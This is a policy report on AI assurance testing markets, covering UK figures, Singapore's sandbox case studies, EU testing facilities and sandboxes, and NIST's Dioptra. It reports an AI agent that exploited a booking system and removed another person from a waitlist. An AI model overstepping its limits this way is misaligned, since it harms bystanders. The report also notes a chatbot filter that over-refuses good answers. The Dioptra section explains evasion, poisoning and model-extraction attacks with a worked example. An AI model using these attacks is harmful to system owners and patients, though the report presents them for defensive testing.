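The UK government estimates that 524 firms were active in Britain's AI assurance market in 2024, adding about £1.01 billion of value and employing some 12,500 people. It thinks the value added could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Independent third-party providers make up a fairly small part of the market, and the government's 2024 analysis identified only 161 assurance firms based in the UK.

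A free public tool could hurt these firms. Suppose a consultant charges small businesses £3,000 to review how they manage AI and recommend improvements. AIME's planned ratings and action points would have provided a rough version of the same service for free. Some clients would have settled for that, and investors might hesitate to fund a company whose product the government could give away.

The opposing argument is that most firms currently buy nothing, so testers have few sales to lose. If 100 of 1,000 small firms pay for an AI check and a free tool persuades 30 of them to stop, testers still gain customers overall if the tool reveals problems that lead more than 30 of the other 900, about one in thirty, to hire someone. If 600 of the 1,000 were already paying and the same 30% stopped, testers would need to win 180 of the remaining 400, or nearly half, to replace them. Crowding out is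 therefore a bigger danger in a mature market than in a young one. CDEI found that lack of demand was a high-priority barrier in two of its three sectors, so testers could gain more from new customers than they could lose from the few they have.

Cyber Essentials supports this argument up to a point. By 2024 it had created work for more than 340 certification bodies and 900 assessors. Holders were also more likely to buy other kinds of assurance: 26% had ISO 27001, a more demanding security standard, against 11% of organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials. Pye Tait Consulting weighted the second group to match the first by size and nation, so the gap is not just because holders are bigger. Some holders also reported that, after certifying, they got ISO 27001 or commissioned penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. Firms that care about security would be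 more likely to buy all of these anyway, but the figures don't suggest that firms bought Cyber Essentials instead of the more expensive ISO 27001.

Cyber Essentials is a limited precedent because it isn't free. The government sets the standard and private companies charge to check firms against it, so the scheme pays the industry by design. AIME had no role for an assessor, and DSIT never published the recommendations that would show whether AIME would have sent firms to private testers.

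Companies that sell dashboards for testing chatbots have to compete with free tools such as Inspect and Moonshot, and may well lose, but those that sell expert judgment can use the same tools and save the cost of writing their own. The testing companies that joined Singapore's AI Verify Foundation presumably don't expect its free toolkit to ruin them. The lender's two analysts might pay someone to run a free tool for them and explain the result.

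False reassurance is the more serious risk for testers and for everyone else. In Pye Tait Consulting's surveys, organisations that had never been certified under Cyber Essentials were about as confident in their security as those that had, and several certified organisations said the process had exposed weaknesses they didn't know about. A lender that gave itself good marks on a free questionnaire could easily conclude it didn't need a tester, whereas under Cyber Essentials an assessor can at least refuse the certificate.

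## Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which pairs firms with outside testers

The Global AI Assurance Sandbox introduces firms that have built LLM applications to specialist companies that can test them. Singapore's IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started it as a pilot in February 2025 and made it permanent that July. Unlike AI Verify and Inspect, the sandbox requires a firm to let an outsider examine its application, and in return the firm gets an external test.

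At the July launch, Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, compared AI applications to home appliances and cars, which people wouldn't use without proper testing. Siew (2025) reports in *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections* that Teo called the lack of testing for AI "a serious gap".

### Why a test of the model isn't enough

The companies that make LLMs already test them, as do government institutes and universities. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons why a firm can't rely on those tests alone. The first is context, since a made-up answer that an internal helpdesk could tolerate might harm a hospital patient. The second is complexity, because the firm connects the LLM to its own data and software, and any of these parts can fail.

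Thirteen of the 17 applications in the pilot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the firm's documents and gives the LLM the passages it finds. Suppose the small lender's chatbot works this way. The search finds the right passage for 95% of questions, the LLM answers correctly from the right passage 95% of the time, and a safety filter lets through 97% of the correct answers. The customer then gets a correct answer only

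0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 88%

of the time. A test of the LLM alone would show a failure rate of 5%, when the real one is more than twice that.

Changi Airport's chatbot has a similar chain of parts. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), an LLM writes each reply and another module reviews it for safety before the traveller sees it. This review can be too strict and block good replies from the LLM, so the pilot also measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

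### What the pilot found

The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions, and the applications covered ten industries. Each application had to use an LLM or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be live or intended for release. The tester had to come from outside the firm and test the application itself, not its documentation. IMDA and the Foundation did not ask for the results.

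Deciding what to test took so long that little time was left for running the tests. Deployers worried most about accuracy, a concern in 15 of the 17 cases, compared with nine for harmful content and five for unfair bias. Public benchmarks were little help with accuracy, so most testers wrote questions for the specific application or simulated unusual situations. In 13 cases, testers had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. Experts often had to label real records first, and some applications had no historical data.

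Most tests used a few hundred cases, which is too few to catch rare failures. If an application fails on a share *p* of questions, a test of *n* representative questions has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of revealing at least one failure. The table shows how common failures must be for this chance to reach 95%.

| Test cases | Failure rate needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
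| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

By the formula above, a tester would need about 92,000 prompts to have 99.99% confidence of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, and only two of the testing firms ran tests on anything like that scale. Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote in the pilot report that about 10,000 would be enough, but that many would reveal such a failure only 63% of the time. He is right that nobody can write so many prompts by hand, and Guardrails AI used an LLM to generate large numbers of them for the airport chatbot.

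Large tests also need automated scoring. In 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the Foundation gives both figures), the tester used an LLM as a judge, and people usually checked some of its scores. Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC warned that such a judge's scores depend heavily on its instructions, that it can't easily explain them, and that it may be biased if it belongs to the same model family as the application. PwC had not yet seen that bias in its own tests.

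The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of judge. One common measure, "faithfulness", compares an answer with the documents it is based on. Suppose the lender's loan terms don't mention cheques and its chatbot tells a customer that cheques are fine. The answer fails if faithfulness means the terms support it, but passes if faithfulness only means the terms don't contradict it. Averages can also hide a serious error. A summary of a medical report could get nine facts out of ten right and still be useless if the one it gets wrong is the number of polyps.

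Ten testers used their own testing platforms, but they could not easily install these inside the deployers' networks during the short pilot. Deployers instead had to give testers access to their applications through an API or send them records of inputs and outputs, with safeguards such as removing names. In at least two cases, the deployer let the tester into a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

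Confidentiality, privacy or security rules caused difficulties in five of the 17 cases. They restricted testers' access to test data, to the application's standing instructions and sometimes to the application itself. Confidentiality was a smaller obstacle than test data, but the pilot included only firms that had agreed to let a tester in, so it can't show how many others stayed out because of confidentiality.

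### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, had built an application to summarise colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommend when each patient should return. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the application used a version of Anthropic's Claude to extract key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and apply American medical guidelines. The hospital wanted to know whether it could trust an automatic score enough to stop checking every summary by hand.

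The hospital gave its tester, the consulting company SoftServe, about 100 anonymised reports with correct answers from its own experts. SoftServe worked in a secure staging environment. Ordinary text is hard to score automatically, so the hospital changed the application's instructions to make the application list eight facts in a fixed format, which meant the tested version differed slightly from the original.

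SoftServe compared the eight facts and the recommendation with the experts' answers. It also wrote the guidelines as a short program to check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. This check did not need an LLM as a judge, so anyone could inspect the rules behind a verdict.

Checking the facts separately was worthwhile because the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. Suppose, to simplify, that a guideline calls for an early return if a patient has either many polyps or one large one. An application that miscounts the polyps will still be right about a patient who also has a large one, but wrong about one who doesn't. Testing only the final recommendation for the first patient would miss the problem. SoftServe also found recommendations with unclear reasons and unusual cases that its own program didn't cover.

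The case study also concludes that extracting facts one at a time is much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. This is harder to accept because the case study describes the facts extracted one at a time as the gold standard, the set of correct answers that SoftServe used to mark the others. Those facts would therefore look accurate even if they were wrong.

The published version leaves out the scores, so a doctor at another hospital can't tell how many reports the application got wrong. Readers also can't tell whether the new method was more reliable than the hospital's old automatic score, which the test was partly meant to find out. Even if the application had made no errors on 100 reports, its true failure rate could have been as high as about 3%. The hospital and SoftServe thought 100 reports couldn't capture the variety of real ones and suggested validating 1,000.

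### A bank's emails to wealthy clients

Standard Chartered, an international bank, had an application that drafted investment emails for its relationship managers to send to clients. The AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how PwC tested it without seeing real clients' data. The bank supplied 20 invented client profiles, each with two draft emails, along with extracts from its market forecasts, a library of email templates and the application's standing instructions. The bank and PwC then invented more clients, including unusual ones. Bank staff ran the application themselves and sent PwC the drafts.

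This arrangement protects confidentiality well, but PwC had to trust the bank to send every draft, not just the good ones. There's no sign that the bank withheld any. Still, a buyer who wanted proof would prefer a tester that could run the application itself.

PwC used an LLM to look for claims in each draft that the client's data contradicted or didn't support. It also turned the bank's instructions, such as not promising returns in an email, into a checklist and had the LLM mark each draft against it. Experts independently marked some of the drafts to check the LLM's verdicts. The checklist doesn't test whether the bank's instructions are any good.

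To test consistency, PwC had several drafts written from the same data and measured their cosine similarity. Software converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where *a* and *b* are the lists for two drafts. A result of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, so the drafts are very close in meaning. This is a rough measure for financial advice, because two emails that differ only in recommending 10% or 40% in shares would probably score close to 1.

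The bank spent about 100 hours on the test and PwC about 520. Both firms also needed considerable time for contracts and internal risk reviews before starting, partly because they had few precedents to follow.

PwC's findings are confidential. The case study mentions only "strengths and ambiguities" in the application, and it carries a disclaimer against relying on the document for any purpose outside the pilot. The case study is useful to other banks planning a similar test, but it gives clients no reason to trust the emails.

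### Joining the sandbox and paying for the test

The permanent sandbox has much the same rules as the pilot, but IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) also requires each test to add to what IMDA and the Foundation know, for example by covering an untested industry, a different risk or an AI agent. That rule suits a government that wants to learn how to test AI, but it could exclude many ordinary firms. The lender might not get in, because its question-and-answer chatbot resembles several that the sandbox has already tested.

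A firm that gets in meets possible testers through the Foundation and negotiates terms with one. The two then have three months to finish the test and write a case study. They work on their own systems because the sandbox doesn't provide a software environment. Regulators may observe unless the firm refuses. Passing the test doesn't bring regulatory approval.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. Of these, 17 came from the pilot, so the permanent sandbox had added 13 in about ten months. The new ones included an accounting application with AI agents and a voice chatbot that trains medical students to talk to patients.

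The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* shows that three deployers returned after the pilot: Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the chatbot supplier Fourtitude. All three worked with a different tester the second time, and the hospital and NCS brought a new application. This is evidence of repeated use, but not of routine testing. The hospital and SoftServe noted that regular automatic testing would require either a lot of integration work or extra steps for staff.

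IMDA charges nothing for its guidance and introductions, but the testing company may charge. IMDA warned that a tester that had already done one free test might be especially keen to get paid for the next. In 2025 IMDA was working on a subsidy for part of the deployer's bill, and one of the criteria was that the testing be done in Singapore. The AI Verify Foundation offers "limited funding" on its sandbox page but doesn't give an amount, so a small firm can't work out its share of the bill before it applies.

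Testing costs could vary widely. Many tests in the pilot took the firm and its tester a combined 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, but the hospital's took about 30 hours and the bank's took 620. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, PwC's 520 hours on the bank's test would have cost $78,000. The LLMs used in that test cost only a few hundred dollars, so lower model prices won't make such tests much cheaper.

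Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the airport's testers, complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity" of testing, especially for firms without LLM experts or big security budgets. Miailhe sells testing and would presumably welcome a subsidy. Martin Saerbeck of AIQURIS, another testing company, told the AI Verify Foundation that running tests was easy compared with knowing which ones to run and how to interpret the results. If he is right, an outside tester gives a small firm expertise that free software can't, though the firm still has to supply people who know the business.

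### What a firm has to publish

Every participant must publish a case study. It covers the application's purpose and broad design, the underlying model, the risks, the tests, the thresholds for a good result, the difficulties and the hours spent. Only the deployer and the tester see the scores, unless one of them asks to share the scores with a regulator. Firms can apparently stay anonymous, since four of the 30 case studies describe the deployer only in general terms, such as "Retailer".

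These terms protect a firm from the worst embarrassment, because an application that fails its test can have the same sort of case study as one that passes. Buyers therefore learn very little about quality from a case study. They do learn that the firm let an outsider examine the application, and they can ask for the full report, in which case the firm will have to explain any refusal.

The duty to publish may still deter some firms. A start-up whose main advantage is the design of its application won't want to describe it, even in outline. A recruitment company might worry that a rejected applicant's lawyer will read about a bias test and demand the results. Some testers in the pilot were also reluctant to reveal their methods, particularly for adversarial attacks, and the Foundation took this into account when writing the report.

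Other firms want the publicity, because a case study on a government-backed website could help them sell their products. Five of the pilot's 17 deployers had built their applications for business clients. Several other participants are public bodies, which have their own reasons to support a government programme. A private firm with an internal tool has less to gain, although some have joined, including the property company City Developments.

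### The Starter Kits and accredited testers

Participants in the pilot wanted common standards, so that two testers examining the same system would reach the same result. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists this among their requests, along with accreditation for testing companies. Without these measures, a deployer that disliked one tester's findings could hire another.

IMDA responded with the Starter Kit, the guide that Project Moonshot's newer tests are based on. It published a draft in May 2025 and, after more than 60 companies commented, released the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) in January. The worked example in the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* tests for data leaks and uses GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the judge, though a firm should probably pick a newer one.

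The kit is voluntary even inside the sandbox, though IMDA wants to know why if a participant ignores any part of it. This flexibility is sensible while methods are still changing, but it means two tests "based on the Starter Kit" may have little in common. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI. It would cover benchmarks and red-teaming, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

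In October 2026 IMDA released a second kit, for AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes a case in Australia where an agent asked to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. The agent might have passed a test that checked only the outcome, so the new kit also covers the tools an agent uses, the information it reads and whether it keeps to its permissions. Firms are supposed to keep monitoring and retesting agents after release.

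The AI Tester Accreditation Programme addresses a different doubt, whether the tester is competent. Teo announced it on 18 May 2026 and told The Edge Singapore that deployers naturally ask, "who can I trust as a tester?" The Foundation checks a testing company's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts a year. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), accreditation covers only specific skills, so a company accredited to test chatbots may not be qualified to test agents.

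The first five accredited companies, announced in October, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five or their parent firms had taken part in the pilot, so the Foundation had seen how they work. Newcomers may wonder whether they can get accredited as easily.

Accreditation should help the lender avoid an incompetent tester. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee the safety of any system a company tests, and that a test result doesn't cover later changes to the system. The criteria include no separate requirement for independence from the paying client. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, treats the independence of assurance providers as an open question. A simple way to check the programme would be to have all five companies test the same chatbot,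 and to publish how far their results agree.

### A more intrusive method

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a third-party assurance method that covers much more than the sandbox's technical tests. The assessor interviews everyone with a role in the system, from the leaders who commissioned it to the people it affects, and collects its data, code, models and documents. The assessor then gives each stage of the system's life two ratings, one for how the team worked and one for the result, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

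An assessor would ask the lender questions that a sandbox test leaves out, such as whether the chatbot serves customers better than the staff who used to answer the phone, and who notices if it gets worse. A technically excellent chatbot could do badly on both. But the lender would have to hand over far more material than Standard Chartered gave PwC, and its two analysts would spend a lot of time in interviews.

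Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. One labelled business documents for a large company, which had already stopped using it, and the other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, in sessions of one to two hours. None of the eleven represented the people affected by the systems, although the method calls for this and housing applicants had the most at stake. Six outside experts also commented after a ten-minute presentation.

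Kim and colleagues describe their evidence as exploratory. To find out whether assurance improves AI systems, they would want a randomised study that follows organisations over several years. The sandbox has covered many more applications, but its results are confidential, so outsiders can't use them to answer that question either.

Singapore could easily copy the lowest of the Carnegie Mellon method's four overall grades, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". Under that method, an assessor who couldn't see enough has to say so in the report. A sandbox case study may mention restricted access as a difficulty, but it doesn't have to state whether the tester saw enough to reach a conclusion.

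## Europe's subsidised testing facilities and regulatory sandboxes

The European Union (EU) supports AI testing through Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) and regulatory sandboxes. TEFs are networks of laboratories, hospitals and other sites where firms can try out AI products, often at a discount. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, in which a public authority supervises a firm's trial of an AI system and advises the firm on how to comply. Singapore's sandbox also involves outside parties, but no regulator runs it and it does not relax any legal requirements.

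### Testing in hospitals and on production lines

The four facilities are agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for healthcare, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. The European Commission says it funds them jointly with the member states, with €40–60 million for each and more than €220 million in total. The small lender's credit model falls outside all four sectors.

The facilities accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, on a nine-step scale from a basic idea to a product in normal use. A firm therefore needs a working prototype before it applies. Small firms often get stuck at this stage because, according to Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, realistic places to test are scarce and expensive.

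TEF-Health, a network of 52 partners in nine countries, offers testing that depends on physical facilities and equipment, unlike software that a firm can download and run on a laptop. A firm can rent a simulated operating room from a Lyon hospital group for €1,800, or have the group test a surgical robot for €5,000–15,000. Other partners offer MRI scanners, laboratories that analyse how people walk, and a "living lab" for products aimed at older people.

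Software firms can also benefit, because some hospitals supply real patient data for tests. A firm's own test images tend to come from the same hospitals as its training images, so its model may do worse on another hospital's scanner. TEF-Health (2026) says its customers include Kiwok, which makes a remote heart monitor, and Health Force, which wanted to show that AI could handle hospital administration securely.

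### What a small firm pays

A twelve-person start-up whose software looks for fractures in X-rays could buy three tests from LNE, a French testing laboratory, at the prices in TEF-Health's list.

| LNE service | List price |
|---|---|
| Checking the quality of the dataset | €3,000–6,000 |
| Measuring performance on test data | €6,000–12,000 |
| Testing robustness | €3,000–6,000 |
| Total | €12,000–24,000 |

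If the start-up doesn't know how to test its product, LNE will design a method for another €3,000–6,000.

LNE takes any subsidy directly off the price. TEF-Health calculates the exact price when a firm asks for a service, so the start-up can't work out its bill from the list. If the three tests cost €24,000 and the discount is 60%, the start-up pays €9,600 and the other €14,400 counts as state aid. EU law restricts such aid because governments could use it to favour their own firms, but it exempts small amounts, known as de minimis aid. A TEF-Health customer can receive up to €300,000 of de minimis aid over three years.

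The limit hardly matters to a start-up that has had no other aid, since the discount on these tests uses less than 5% of it. But if the start-up had already received €290,000 in aid for other projects, the discount could be at most €10,000 and the start-up's bill would rise to €14,000.

Discounts also vary by place. In its Portuguese call for applicants, TEF-Health offered them only to firms established in Portugal. Foreign firms could apply but had to pay full price. One of the two legal routes had a lower ceiling of €220,000. In manufacturing, *TEF* (Barbieri, 2025) advertised free testing for start-ups and small firms on behalf of an Italian partner in AI-MATTERS. CIIRC, a Czech institute in the same sector, charges large companies market rates and lets small ones apply for support.

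The application could put firms off more than the price. TEF-Health expects to take nine weeks to evaluate an application, and the firm gets quotations and negotiates a contract only after that. A start-up could easily retrain its model in that time. TEF-Health's Europe-wide call also excludes firms with shareholders from outside the European Economic Area, which is a harsh rule for start-ups with American investors.

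The scoring favours new products over routine testing. Evaluators give each applicant marks from 1 to 7 on six criteria, including novelty, unmet medical need and whether the service will raise the product's readiness level. In the Portuguese call, an applicant needed a weighted average of 5. The readiness criterion carried 20% of the weight, and evaluators could give only a 1 or a 7 for it. A firm that got the 1 therefore needed an average of

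(5 − 0.2 × 1) / 0.8 = 6

on everything else. That's a high bar for a firm that merely wants to retest a finished product after an update, which is the sort of repeated use that counts as adoption.

### Sandboxes under the amended AI Act

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Each member state now has until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to have at least one AI sandbox running, either its own or one shared with other member states. The Commission's AI Office may also open an EU-level sandbox for certain systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model.

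A firm applies to the authority, which must reply within three months. The two agree on a sandbox plan, and the firm then develops or tests its system under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with real users. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and results. If the firm asks, it also gets written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

The main legal benefit of a sandbox is protection from fines. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authorities can't impose administrative fines on a participant for breaching the Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The firm still has to compensate anyone its experiment harms, and the authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced.

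Small firms can use AI regulatory sandboxes for free, except for "exceptional costs", according to the European Commission's *Article 58*. The Commission set the detailed rules in November 2026. Their preamble appears in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. Authorities must warn small firms of exceptional costs in advance, and can charge larger firms no more than the actual cost of the service. Small firms also get priority if they meet the selection criteria.

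Those criteria include how innovative the system is and how much the regulator would learn from it. If the small lender were in the EU, its credit model would count as high-risk under the Act, so it would have good reason to want a regulator's advice. But the regulator might learn very little from a conventional credit model, and could give the place to an applicant with a more unusual system.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned in April that countries might fund their sandboxes unequally and that firms might pick the least strict one. The November rules are meant to prevent this with common criteria, templates and mutual recognition of results, but they can't give a poorly funded authority more engineers. EU governments are also trying to align sandboxes outside AI. The Commission proposed a non-binding recommendation in September (Divissenko,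 *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026), and member states agreed on common principles in early December (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

### Secrets and the regulator

*Article 78* of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Both the firm and the authority must explicitly agree before the exit report is published, and the Commission needs the firm's agreement to read it.

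These terms give firms decent protection against competitors, and more than Singapore's sandbox, where every participant has to publish a case study. But they do little for a firm that mainly worries about the regulator. The authority keeps its usual supervisory powers, so a firm that reveals a dangerous fault may have to fix it or stop the trial. A cautious lawyer might advise the firm to look for faults privately, perhaps with a free tool, before applying.

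The testing facilities have no single confidentiality rule of this kind for their customers. In the Portuguese call, TEF-Health said that the contract between the firm and the service provider determines whether the firm keeps its intellectual property. The X-ray start-up should therefore settle who owns the results, and who may reuse its images, before it sends anything.

Another change in the Omnibus may favour in-house tests. It lets firms process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias, but one condition is that no other party gets access to the data. A firm that relies on this permission apparently can't share that data with an outside tester, but it could still run a fairness test on its own machines with a toolkit such as AI Verify.

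### How many firms have used them

TEF-Health had served 100 organisations under 158 contracts by late 2026, nearly four years after the project began, according to its *Impact* page. Of the 98 whose size it had recorded, 95% were small or medium-sized. The page lists only 73 organisations that have asked for support, so some customers presumably did not come through a support request.

TEF-Health's 100 customers have signed contracts, but that is a small number for a project of this size. Its budget of €40–60 million works out at €400,000–600,000 for each organisation served so far. This comparison is a little unfair, because the money also pays for equipment and the project has another year to run. Still, the public catalogue lists 346 services, so if each contract was for one service, more than half have never had a customer.

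Some organisations must have signed more than one contract, but they didn't necessarily return after a first test. They may have bought several tests at once, as the X-ray start-up would. Only 23 of the 158 contracts were cross-border, which is disappointing for a European network but unsurprising if discounts depend on where a firm is established.

TEF-Health also reports that products rose by an average of 0.9 readiness levels per service. Firms declare their own level when they apply, and selection favours those that expect to move up. Many would presumably have made some progress without the service.

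*Bridging governance and growth* (2026), by the Datasphere Initiative, a non-profit that works on data governance, studies why firms join AI sandboxes. The Initiative counted 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, and classed 46 as regulatory, 15 as operational (offering technical testing or infrastructure) and 13 as a mixture. The count does not reflect how many participants each sandbox has.

Firms named several barriers: sandboxes with too narrow a scope, limited access to data, rigid oversight, slow reviews, and uncertainty about what happens after the trial. That uncertainty is probably the hardest to fix. A start-up could spend six months with one country's regulator and still not know whether another country's regulator will accept the result. Firms did not name price as a barrier, perhaps because many sandboxes are free.

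The Datasphere Initiative found that a place in a sandbox can make a start-up more credible to investors. Sandboxes also offer mentoring, expert advice and the company of other participants, none of which comes with free software. Start-ups valued these most, according to the initiative's deputy director, Sophie Tomlinson.

### Whether a legal duty brings firms in

If the law requires firms to show that their AI is safe, they should have a strong reason to use a cheap testing service. But the result has to count towards compliance, and the requirement has to take effect soon enough to concern them.

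Firms can use the exit report and written proof from a sandbox in a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Assessors must take these documents "positively into account" and speed up the process "to a reasonable extent". Under the November rules, however, leaving a sandbox doesn't create a presumption of conformity, so the firm still has to go through the assessment.

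A facility's report has no such status in the sandbox provisions, which mention the facilities only as partners or places to send participants. LNE advertises that its services prepare small firms for the AI Act and can lead to CE marking, the label a product needs for sale under many EU safety laws. A good test report would help the X-ray start-up's case, and it could help more if the start-up did the test inside a sandbox, because the authority could then include the results in its exit report.

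The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers reasonably argued that the technical standards and national authorities were late. Without standards, a laboratory can't be sure what to test for, so some early tests might have wasted money.

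TEF-Health's discounted services end by 31 December 2027. Under the new dates, that is 29 days after the first set of duties begins and seven months before the duties for medical devices begin. Unless somebody extends the funding, the X-ray start-up will lose its discount when it most needs the test.

Firms can also delay the duties by launching early. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a firm that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A firm with a nearly finished product may therefore prefer to launch it quickly rather than spend months in a sandbox.

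The Omnibus moved most AI requirements for machinery into the separate EU law on machines, and the Commission has until August 2028 to write them. AI Act sandboxes are open to machinery only once those requirements are in place. Until then, a robot maker can still pay for a test at AI-MATTERS, but it won't know exactly which rules the robot has to satisfy.

TEF-Health publishes running totals rather than monthly figures, so it is hard to tell whether the facilities have already lost customers because of the delay. The effect in healthcare may be modest, because medical devices already need evidence of safety under older laws, and much of TEF-Health's catalogue, such as usability tests and clinical evaluations, helps firms comply with those laws. This suggests that a legal duty creates demand for testing. But even with that duty in force, TEF-Health attracted only 100 organisations, since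 firms can also meet it through private laboratories or their own hospital partners.

### Making one assessment serve many firms

Companies that build and buy AI have started their own effort to cut the cost of compliance. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Appia Foundation in June. Its 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard, Siemens and Armilla AI. Appia plans to turn general standards into public specifications with criteria that an assessor can check.

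The specifications will come in modules, so that each firm assesses only the parts it is responsible for. If an LLM's developer shows that the model meets the relevant modules, firms that build on it can reuse that evidence. For example, if 200 firms would each spend €6,000 on much the same test of one LLM, a single shared assessment could save nearly all of the combined €1.2 million.

This could especially help the small lender, which cannot examine the LLM behind its chatbot. It would also help the LLM's developer, which could answer questions from one assessor instead of 200 customers and reveal confidential details to far fewer people.

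The saving would be limited because the lender would still have to test its chatbot as a whole, and the shared evidence would no longer be valid whenever the developer changed the model.

Some of Appia's members make products that will be assessed against its specifications, so they have an interest in criteria they can easily meet. The Linux Foundation promises neutral governance and open publication, which should at least let outsiders see how demanding the criteria are. Meeting them won't by itself give a firm a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, which comes from following European harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. For now, a firm would have to persuade its customers and regulators to give weight to an Appia assessment.

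## NIST's Dioptra software and its tests on data that firms never see

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers two kinds of AI test. Dioptra is free software that attacks a model and measures how much worse it performs, and firms run it on their own machines with their own data. For NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit finished software, which NIST runs on photographs the developers never see before publishing the scores. Hundreds of developers have taken the face recognition tests. There is hardly any public evidence that companies use Dioptra, although it requires them to disclose much less. In July 2026 NIST extended testing on hidden data to other kinds of AI.

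### What Dioptra measures

Dioptra began as a research project. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner et al., 2021) describes a modular design that lets researchers swap in different datasets, models, attacks or defences. NIST originally built it to test image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, but users can adapt it to other models, such as those for speech recognition, according to SC Media.

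Dioptra covers three kinds of attack, and the start-up that looks for fractures in X-rays could suffer any of them. An evasion attack alters the input so that the model gets it wrong. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 50,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the results and reports a fracture if the total is above zero. Every weight is 0.001 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the weights can shift each pixel by 1% of the brightness range in whichever direction lowers the total, which then falls by

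50,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.5.

That hides any fracture with a total below 0.5, and a doctor probably wouldn't notice anything odd about the image. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.002. A model can therefore work well on grainy images and still be easy to fool on purpose.

A poisoning attack corrupts the training data. If the start-up buys labelled X-rays and somebody has marked certain fractures as healthy bone, the model learns to miss fractures like those. The start-up may not notice if its test images come from the same supplier, because those images could be mislabelled in the same way.

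In an oracle attack, the attacker sends the model many inputs and uses the answers to learn about its parameters or training data. A competitor could send the start-up's service 100,000 X-rays and train a copy on the answers. An attacker might also work out whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data, which would worry the hospital that supplied it.

A typical experiment measures the model's accuracy before an attack, during it, and with a defence in place, such as cleaning the training data. If accuracy falls from 95% to 40% and the defence brings it back to 80%, the start-up knows how much the defence helps against that attack. It still doesn't know how the model would fare against an attack that nobody has added to Dioptra. The software records every element of an experiment, so the start-up can repeat the experiment on the next version of its model or show an auditor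 what it did.

### Free software with few known users

NIST released version 1.0.0 of Dioptra on 26 July 2024, after two years of open development. Confidentiality is hardly an obstacle, because a firm can run Dioptra locally without sharing its model. The law firm Pillsbury recommends this in *AI Testing*, but warns firms to check their contracts before testing an AI service they have bought. The small lender, for example, might need permission to attack the LLM behind its chatbot.

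Computing power could be a bigger problem. SC Media reports that experiments typically need a lot of it, and that NIST officially tested Dioptra on a server with four graphics processors, the chips that most AI models run on. A small firm is unlikely to own such a server but could rent one. Dioptra's tutorials are meant for people with little programming experience.

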